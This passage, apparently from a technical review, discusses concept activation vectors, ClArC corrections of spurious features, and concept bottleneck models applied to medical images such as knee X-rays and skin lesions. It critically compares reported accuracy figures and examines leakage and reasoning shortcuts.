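states the prior knowledge exactly, and needs neither a CAV nor a teacher. IIWW already learned from time-lapse videos on the assumption that reflectance stays constant. The rendered concept images would be suitable too, since each set shows the same objects under 44 lamp positions. *Concept Distillation* doesn't include this comparison, so it doesn't show that CAVs are a good way to express knowledge that people can already write as an equation. They seem more useful for concepts such as age, for which nobody has an equation.

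### A low score and a remaining dependence

A concept loss can only remove what the CAV represents. Suppose a concept adds 1 to a layer's first activation and leaves the second unchanged, and the same random noise affects both. A classifier can detect the concept perfectly by subtracting the second activation from the first, which cancels the noise. Its CAV is therefore $(0.71,-0.71)$, although the concept moves activations along $(1,0)$. A network whose score is the sum of the two activations has the gradient $(1,1)$, which is at a right angle to this CAV. Its concept loss is zero, but adding the concept still raises its score by 1. An entangled CAV, which also represents other features, can instead teach the network to ignore something it needs.

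The CAV can also become outdated during training. In one of Gupta and colleagues' runs on ColorMNIST, the concept loss fell from 106 to 9.5 in 199 steps. (These values must include some scaling, since a cosine can't exceed 1.) When they recomputed the CAV, the loss jumped to 20.6, so measuring along the old CAV had missed more than half of the remaining sensitivity. They kept the CAVs fixed in the reported experiments because the loss was still far below its starting value and recomputing the CAV changed the final accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points. This justifies the choice in practice, but a low concept loss measured along a fixed CAV shouldn't count as evidence that the network ignores the concept.

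On ColorMNIST, the rise in accuracy on digits with inverted colours is much better evidence than the TCAV scores that the network came to rely less on colour. The TCAV score for colour fell from 0.52 to 0.21, which Gupta and colleagues present as a large drop in sensitivity. But Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Hope to Safety* that a network that ignores a concept should score about 0.5. By this standard, the treatment moved the score in the wrong direction. The untreated network's score was already close to 0.5, even though it relied on colour so heavily that it misclassified nearly every test digit.

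### Other corrections based on CAVs

Most work on correcting networks with CAVs belongs to the Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) family of methods, which *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from people around it. A-ClArC adds the unwanted feature to the activations of every image and retrains the later layers, so that the feature no longer helps. P-ClArC sets every image's activations to the same value along the CAV, which removes the feature without retraining.

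Dreyer and colleagues instead penalise the square of the sensitivity score along the CAV. Their method, RR-ClArC, resembles the concept loss but differs from it in three useful ways. Its penalty depends on the size of the sensitivity as well as the angle. It takes the gradient from the network's actual output instead of from prototypes. It also freezes all layers up to the one with the CAV, so the CAV can't become outdated.

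They also measured how well CAVs match the true direction of a feature, by adding the feature to images and recording how the activations changed. In VGG-16, CAVs from classifiers such as support vector machines had an average cosine similarity below 0.6 with the true direction. A CAV computed from the covariance between the activations and the concept labels exceeded 0.9. For yes/no labels, this CAV has the same direction as the difference of means, which was also the most stable choice in Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments. *Concept Distillation* used logistic regression, so simply switching to the difference of means might improve it.

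The table shows VGG-16's accuracy in per cent before and after correction with RR-ClArC. The experimenters inserted the first three features, while the link between collars and dark hair was already in the data.

| Task and misleading feature | Images without it | Images with it | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-rays, extra brightness | 78.8 → 78.8 | 49.8 → 77.7 | 0.86 → 0.52 |
| Skin lesions, message hidden in pixel values | 76.2 → 74.3 | 34.9 → 57.0 | 0.84 → 0.49 |
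| ImageNet objects, timestamp | 68.7 → 68.5 | 43.5 → 62.6 | 0.63 → 0.49 |
| Hair colour, collar | 93.7 → 93.6 | 82.8 → 92.6 | 0.37 → 0.54 |

These results are more convincing than the decomposition scores because accuracy rose on images with the feature and hardly fell on the others. The drop was larger for other networks, such as EfficientNet, whose accuracy fell by 5.5 points on skin lesions without the hidden message. RR-ClArC can also correct a single class, which matters when a feature is misleading for one class and useful for another. For example, a timestamp shouldn't help to identify a fish, but similar digits do help to identify a digital clock.

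A correction can make a network much less accurate. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) describes a network that was 94.4% accurate on clean images of one class and 100% accurate on images with an irrelevant pattern. P-ClArC reduced this gap from 5.6 points to 0.2, but accuracy on the clean images dropped to 16.9%. The network no longer benefited from the pattern because it could hardly recognise the class. A-ClArC reduced the gap to 2.6 points and clean accuracy to 76.8%. The paper promotes a rival method, so there was little reason to tune P-ClArC and A-ClArC carefully.

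In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared P-ClArC and RR-ClArC with other corrections on small datasets with strong biases. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the rest, but the most consistent one, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, doesn't use CAVs. It alters each image until the network's prediction changes, and then an expert, or a model standing in for one, judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. Bender helped develop this method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

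Delzer and Bender also found that many corrections are hard to use because they need labels for the misleading feature. Automatic labelling worked poorly for complex features, and choosing settings such as the strength of a penalty was often difficult because too few images broke the usual pattern. A hospital whose scans nearly all share a bias might likewise have too few exceptions to check whether a correction worked, even if it knew exactly what the network should ignore.

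## Medical knowledge as a layer of named concepts

A concept loss can discourage a network from using a feature, but only if somebody already knows that the feature is misleading. For a concept bottleneck model, experts instead list the features that the label should depend on, and the model has to predict the label from those. Medicine is an obvious place to try this, because doctors have already written down which signs they look for.

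### Grading arthritis from knee X-rays

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays to predict the severity of osteoarthritis. Radiologists had graded severity from 0 to 3 on a version of the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. They had also rated ten concepts, such as bone spurs, calcification and narrowing of the joint space.

The model consists of two functions. The first, $g$, turns the image $x$ into ten concept scores $\hat c$, and the second, $f$, turns these scores into a grade $\hat y$:

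$$x\;\xrightarrow{\;g\;}\;\hat c\;\xrightarrow{\;f\;}\;\hat y .$$

Since $f$ never receives the image, everything that affects the grade has to pass through the ten scores. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the model:

- **Independent:** train $g$ to predict the true concepts from the images, and separately train $f$ to predict the grade from the true concepts.
- **Sequential:** train $g$ first, then train $f$ on the scores that $g$ produces.
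- **Joint:** train both at once, minimising the error in the grade plus $\lambda$ times the error in the concepts.

| Model | Error in the grade (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 |
| Ordinary network, also trained to predict the concepts | 0.425 |

The bottleneck therefore did not reduce accuracy on this task. The last row suggests that much of the small improvement came from the extra labels rather than from the bottleneck. The extra labels also let the sequential model do as well as the ordinary network with about a quarter of the images.

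A user can also correct a concept and see how the grade changes. Suppose that $f$ uses only joint-space narrowing $n$ and bone spurs $s$, with the invented weights

$$\hat y=0.1+0.6\,n+0.3\,s .$$

For one knee, $g$ gives $n=1$ and $s=3$, so the predicted grade is 1.6. A radiologist sees that the apparent spur is an image artefact and sets $s$ to 0, which lowers the prediction to 0.7. If the true grade is 1, this correction reduces the error from 0.6 to 0.3.

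In the experiment, correcting two concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from the stored ratings, so no radiologist took part. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but say that testing this would need a proper study with people. Radiologists also use these concepts to decide the grade, so supplying the true ratings gives the model part of the answer. Corrections may help less at another hospital, since *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) notes that they don't consistently improve performance on medical images that differ from the training data.

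Replacing a model's scores with the true concepts can even increase the error, as it did slightly for a joint model that Koh and colleagues trained with a very small $\lambda$. In the example above, with little penalty on the concepts, $g$ might produce a spur score of half the true value, and $f$ might give it a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.3. The predictions would be the same, but if a radiologist entered the true value of 2, it would add 1.2 to the grade instead of 0.6.

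In a separate experiment, Koh and colleagues tested whether a list of concepts can protect a model from a misleading feature. They pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species always appeared in the same kind of place during training, and then shuffled the places for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds during training. This is evidence that concepts can add useful knowledge, but the protection was only partial, since the joint bottleneck's error was still well above its 19.9% on unaltered photographs.

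### Adding a bottleneck to a finished network

These models need concept labels for the training images, which are scarce in medicine, as the retinopathy study showed. Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoid this requirement by converting a network that has already been trained:

1. Build a concept bank by training a CAV for each concept on 50 images with it and 50 without it. These images can come from another dataset.
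2. For each new image, record the network's activations $a$ and project them onto each CAV $v_i$, which gives the concept score $\hat c_i=a\cdot v_i/\lVert v_i\rVert^2$.
3. Train a linear layer to predict the label from these scores, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero.
4. If accuracy is too low, add a residual part, which predicts whatever the concepts miss directly from the activations.

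With the residual part, the score for a class is

$$b+\sum_i w_i\hat c_i+r\cdot a ,$$

where the training in step 4 changes only the residual weights $r$ and a constant.

They tested this on photographs of skin lesions, using eight concepts from dermatology, such as irregular streaks and blue-whitish veils. The table gives the AUC for telling malignant from benign lesions.

| Skin dataset | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and residual part |
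|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| SIIM-ISIC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that the model with eight concepts performed as well as the original network on both datasets. That is fair for the first, but a drop of 0.085 on the second is substantial. In the model's weights, blue-whitish veils counted towards malignant and regular streaks towards benign, which agrees with what dermatologists know. This is another rediscovery, and it doesn't show that the concepts improved the model.

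The evidence for improvement comes from editing weights. Suppose every training photograph of a table also contains a dog, and the class "table" has weights of 0.5 on "dog", 0.3 on "wood" and 0.2 on "legs". A user who knows that a dog isn't part of what makes something a table can delete the weight on "dog". Doubling the other two weights, to 0.6 and 0.4, keeps the total at 1, so the score for "table" stays comparable with the scores for other classes.

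Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind. In the first, they themselves deleted the concept they knew was misleading. In the second, 30 volunteers, mostly people who work on machine learning, saw the ten largest positive weights for a class and chose which to delete.

| Edit | Accuracy, misleading concept known | Accuracy, users choose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 62.0% |
| Delete the known concept | 68.6% | – |
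| Delete it and rescale the rest | 75.0% | – |
| Delete concepts at random | – | 60.4% |
| Delete the concepts users chose | – | 71.9% |
| Delete the concepts that help most on the test images | – | 74.0% |
| Retrain on images like the test images | 85.9% | 82.4% |

These two experiments are the direct evidence for Piratla and colleagues' claim about prior knowledge, and they are quite convincing for what they test. Every volunteer improved the models on average, spending about 34 seconds per model, while random deletions made the models slightly worse. But the volunteers used common sense about everyday objects, and nobody edited the skin model. The volunteers' results also cover only the class with the misleading concept, so they don't show whether the edits reduced accuracy on other classes.

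The residual part weakens this kind of control because information about the dog can still reach the label through the activations, where the user has no weight to delete. Deleting the known concept and rescaling the rest raised accuracy by 9.3 points without the residual part and by 5.8 points with it.

### Concepts from medical documents

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, give the strongest medical evidence for this approach. Their model, KnoBo, takes its concepts from medical documents and learns to recognise them from images with written descriptions:

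1. Search 5.5 million articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, for the names of the diseases.
2. Have the language model GPT-4 turn the retrieved passages into questions about the image, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?"
3. Use these questions as new searches, and repeat until there are 150 concepts.
4. Have a second language model read the report that accompanies each training image and decide whether each concept is present.
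5. Train a separate classifier for each concept on these answers, using the activations of an image network.
6. Train a linear layer to predict the disease from the 150 concept probabilities.

For X-rays, the descriptions came from a collection of 377,110 images with radiologists' reports. No such collection existed for skin lesions, so Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 with image input to caption 56,590 photographs. The skin concepts are therefore based partly on descriptions written by a model rather than by doctors.

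The last step includes a second kind of prior knowledge. For each disease $y$ and concept $c$, a language model states whether the concept should count for the disease ($p_{y,c}=+1$) or against it ($p_{y,c}=-1$). Training then adds the penalty

$$L_{\text{prior}}=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{y,c}\big|\tanh(w_{y,c})-p_{y,c}\big|$$

for $N$ diseases and $K$ concepts. The function $\tanh$ squeezes each weight into the range from −1 to 1. If a concept should count for the disease, a weight of 2 contributes only 0.04 to the sum, while a weight of −2 contributes 1.96. The penalty can't mark a concept as irrelevant, since a weight of zero contributes 1 whichever sign was expected.

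To test KnoBo, Yang and colleagues built ten datasets with severe confounding. In one, the diseased patients in the training images were of one sex and the healthy patients of the other, and the test images reversed this. Others did the same with age, race, skin colour, position during the X-ray, or hospital. A network that relied only on the confounder would score 100% on images like the training images and 0% on the reversed ones, and guessing would score 50% on both. The researchers also used ten ordinary datasets without added confounding. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

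| Model | X-rays, same confounding | X-rays, reversed | X-rays, ordinary | Skin, same confounding | Skin, reversed | Skin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained vision transformer | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| Linear layer on fixed activations | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
| Network trained on the concept data, no bottleneck | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
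| KnoBo's concepts with a residual part | 95.2 | 30.6 | 74.7 | 92.2 | 52.0 | 81.7 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |

On X-rays with the confounding reversed, KnoBo scored 41.8 points higher than the vision transformer, an image network that relied almost entirely on the confounder. KnoBo scored 7 points lower on X-rays with the original confounding, but this is no real loss, because much of the transformer's accuracy there came from the confounder. KnoBo's loss of 6.2 points on ordinary skin images is more serious. Yang and colleagues attribute the weaker skin results to the lack of a large collection of images for learning the concepts.

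Even with a gain of 41.8 points, KnoBo scored less than 9 points above guessing. In two of the five X-ray tests it did worse than guessing, scoring 38.8% when the confounder was age and 45.3% when it was the patient's position. So the concept scores must still have contained information about age and position, and the final layer used it.

Yang and colleagues also trained a network on the same data as the concept classifiers, but without forcing its predictions through named concepts (third row of the table). It reached 55.1% on reversed X-rays, only 3.7 points below KnoBo, so most of the improvement there seems to come from learning from radiologists' reports. On skin lesions the bottleneck made a larger difference, 11.4 points. KnoBo's concepts offered practically no protection once a residual part was added (fourth row).

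The documents contributed little to accuracy. Yang and colleagues averaged the results of the confounded and ordinary tests into an overall score. With concepts from PubMed, the score was 73.7 for X-rays and 78.2 for skin images. It was 72.9 and 77.7 when GPT-4 proposed concepts without documents, and 72.4 and 77.9 with textbooks. GPT-4 had presumably learned much of the same medicine during its training. The documents do, however, let a doctor look up the passage behind each concept.

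Two medical students rated 30 of the X-ray concepts from PubMed higher for being relevant to diagnosis (3.70 out of 4) than for being verifiable from the image (2.77).

*Concepts from Representations* (2026) takes concepts from the image network's own activations and uses language models that also accept images to describe and score them. The network should therefore be able to detect these concepts, which is not always true of concepts taken from text. But a medical sign that the network never learned will be missing, even if every textbook mentions it.

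### When concept scores carry other information

KnoBo's failures with age and position illustrate the main objection to concept bottlenecks, which is leakage of other information into the concept scores.

Suppose a group contains equal numbers of healthy and severely arthritic knees, and none of them has a bone spur. The true value of the bone spur concept is 0 for every knee, so it can't help predict arthritis. But the concept classifier might give a spur probability of 0.1 to the healthy knees and 0.3 to the arthritic ones, because other signs of arthritis resemble spurs a little. A final layer could then use this probability to separate the two groups perfectly, and its weight on the concept would appear to show that it relies on bone spurs.

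*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this as the information that the scores $\hat c$ add about the label $y$ once the yes/no concepts $c$ are known:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c).$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the label. In the example, it is 1 bit if one knows only that there is no spur, and 0 if one also knows the probability. The leakage is therefore the full 1 bit.

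In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the CAVs of a post-hoc bottleneck with meaningless random directions. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of the original network. Bottlenecks with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than those with the same number of random directions.

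The reason is simple algebra. Suppose that a layer has the activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, and that two meaningless "concepts" have the scores $s_1=2a_1+a_2$ and $s_2=a_1-a_2$. Then

$$a_1=\frac{s_1+s_2}{3},\qquad a_2=\frac{s_1-2s_2}{3},$$

so the final layer can recover both activations and compute whatever the original network would have computed. A real layer has hundreds of activations, but they often vary together, and a smaller number of scores can then preserve most of the information. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a bottleneck uses its concepts. For the skin model with eight dermatological concepts, a comparison with eight random directions would show how much the concepts themselves contributed.

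Schmalwasser and colleagues also checked whether the scores represent the right concepts, which they treat as a separate problem from leakage. They used Elements, the synthetic dataset of shapes that Nicolson used to study overlapping CAVs, because its true concepts are known. The task was to identify one object's shape, colour and texture, which guessing would get right about 3% of the time. They compared the trained final layer with the true rule for combining the concepts.

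| How the concepts were learned | Concepts correct | Label correct, trained final layer | Label correct, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Labelled images that look very different | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |
| True labels, a quarter of them changed at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |

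The trained layer almost always predicted correctly, even when the concepts were wrong, because it had learned to compensate for their errors. Judged only by accuracy, all five models would have seemed equally good.

The last row shows that random errors in the concept labels do little damage. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that errors matter when they are correlated with the activations, because they then don't cancel out over many images. In KnoBo, a language model reads the concepts from reports. If it occasionally misread a report, the concept classifiers would hardly change. But if radiologists mentioned minor findings less often for bedridden patients, a classifier for such a finding could partly learn to detect whether a patient was bedridden.

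Bottlenecks trained in the original way have similar problems. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt, 2021) found that the parts of the image that affected the concept scores didn't correspond to anything meaningful.

### Rounding the scores and measuring the leak

The simplest remedy is to use hard concepts, which means rounding every probability to 0 or 1 before the final layer. In the knee example, 0.1 and 0.3 both become 0 and the leak disappears. But rounding also discards real uncertainty, since a spur with a probability of 0.49 then counts the same as one with a probability of 0.01. It doesn't correct wrong concepts either. If a "spur" classifier actually detects old age, it still does so after rounding, but with a yes/no output.

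Another option is to change the training. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that training a score to predict a concept doesn't prevent it from representing other things, so they add a penalty on any information in a score beyond its own concept.

Removing all the extra information can make predictions less accurate when the list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts bypasses such as a residual part as a form of leakage, and notes that restricting such models to the bottleneck can substantially reduce accuracy. A hospital that only wants accurate predictions may tolerate some leakage, but someone who wants to know which signs predict a disease can't, because the weights would no longer describe the named signs.

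Several groups have proposed ways to measure leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) scores how much more information a predicted concept carries about the label than the true concept does, and compares models with similar accuracy but different amounts of leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) starts with the concepts least related to the label. If a classifier predicts the label much better from the predicted values of these concepts than from their true values, the predicted values must contain information beyond the concepts themselves.

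A low leakage score can be misleading, though. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which reports results from a single training run, an ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052 for leakage about the label, and a design called ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM's score was lower because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so its concept scores didn't explain the prediction.

These measures need true concept labels, which is exactly what users of post-hoc bottlenecks usually lack. Schmalwasser and colleagues offer a check that works without them. Train a classifier to tell the concept images from the images of the actual task, and let $\epsilon$ be its error rate. The estimated difference between the two sets is then

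$$\hat d=2(1-2\epsilon).$$

If the classifier can do no better than guess, $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and the difference is 0. If it is wrong only 10% of the time, the difference is 1.6, and concepts learned on one set may not transfer to the other. On Elements, this estimate correlated at over 0.9 with the actual concept errors. That result comes from only four sets of synthetic images, and the classifier will also detect harmless differences. Still, a hospital could easily run the check before using another hospital's concept bank.

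### Which concepts matter and how they combine

A model can identify every concept correctly and still make the wrong prediction. A doctor knows that bone spurs and joint-space narrowing matter, and also how the two together determine a grade. A concept list specifies only which features matter, so the final layer has to learn from data how they determine the grade.

In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) separate the two using a task with handwritten digits. The model receives two digits and must predict whether their sum is odd. The training data included even–even, odd–odd and odd–even pairs, but no even–odd pairs.

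A model can solve all of these without learning to read digits or add them. It only has to score each digit as 0 if even and 1 if odd, then subtract the second score from the first. This correctly gives 0 for even–even and odd–odd pairs and 1 for odd–even pairs, but it gives −1 for even–odd pairs, which matches neither answer. Bortolotti and colleagues call such a solution a joint reasoning shortcut, because both the concepts and the rule differ from the intended ones.

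They then trained a bottleneck with different kinds of help. With "concept labels", the model learned from the true digits in each image. With "rule examples", the final layer received the true digits with the correct answer. The table shows the F1 score for the label, where 1 is perfect.

| Help during training | Familiar kinds of pairs | Even–odd pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule examples only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
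| Concept labels only | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

All four models looked equally good on familiar pairs. Rule examples alone did not help, because the final layer can't apply a rule about digits if its input scores don't represent digits. More concept labels helped, but even with both the labels and the rule examples, the final layer scored only 0.69 on even–odd pairs when given the true digits. This score also varied a lot between runs, so the layer had not fully learned the rule.

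Bortolotti and colleagues also prove that if the training data and the model's design rule out every shortcut in which each digit has one fixed score, then under certain assumptions any model that fits the data perfectly has learned the intended concepts and rule. Two of these assumptions are that the image always reveals the true concepts and that these concepts determine the label. Both hold for clear digits, but an X-ray may not show a small fracture, and two patients with the same signs can have different diseases.

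Where concept labels exist, learning the rule requires no extra examples, because the same images supply the true concepts and the label. Koh and colleagues' independent training uses the images this way. On knee X-rays, it had the lowest error once all ten concepts had been corrected, but slightly higher error than the other two methods without any corrections. The final layer can learn the rule only for combinations of signs that occur in the training images. If two signs always appear together there, the layer can rely on either, and it may fail for a patient who has only one of them.

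For such patients, somebody has to supply the rule. Deleting the weight of "dog" for tables does this for one concept, and KnoBo's expected signs do it for all 150. But the expected signs give only the direction of each effect, not its size, and a linear layer can't express that one concept matters only when another is present. When Yang and colleagues left out the expected signs, the overall score fell by 2.0 points for X-rays and 0.1 for skin lesions. Replacing the trained concept classifiers with plain CLIP scores lowered it by 3.8 and 4.8 points. In these tests, recognising the concepts was therefore a bigger obstacle than knowing how they combine.

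Doctors could check the rule without images. They could enter combinations of signs that are rare or absent in the training data, such as severe bone spurs with a normal joint space, and judge whether the resulting grades make sense.
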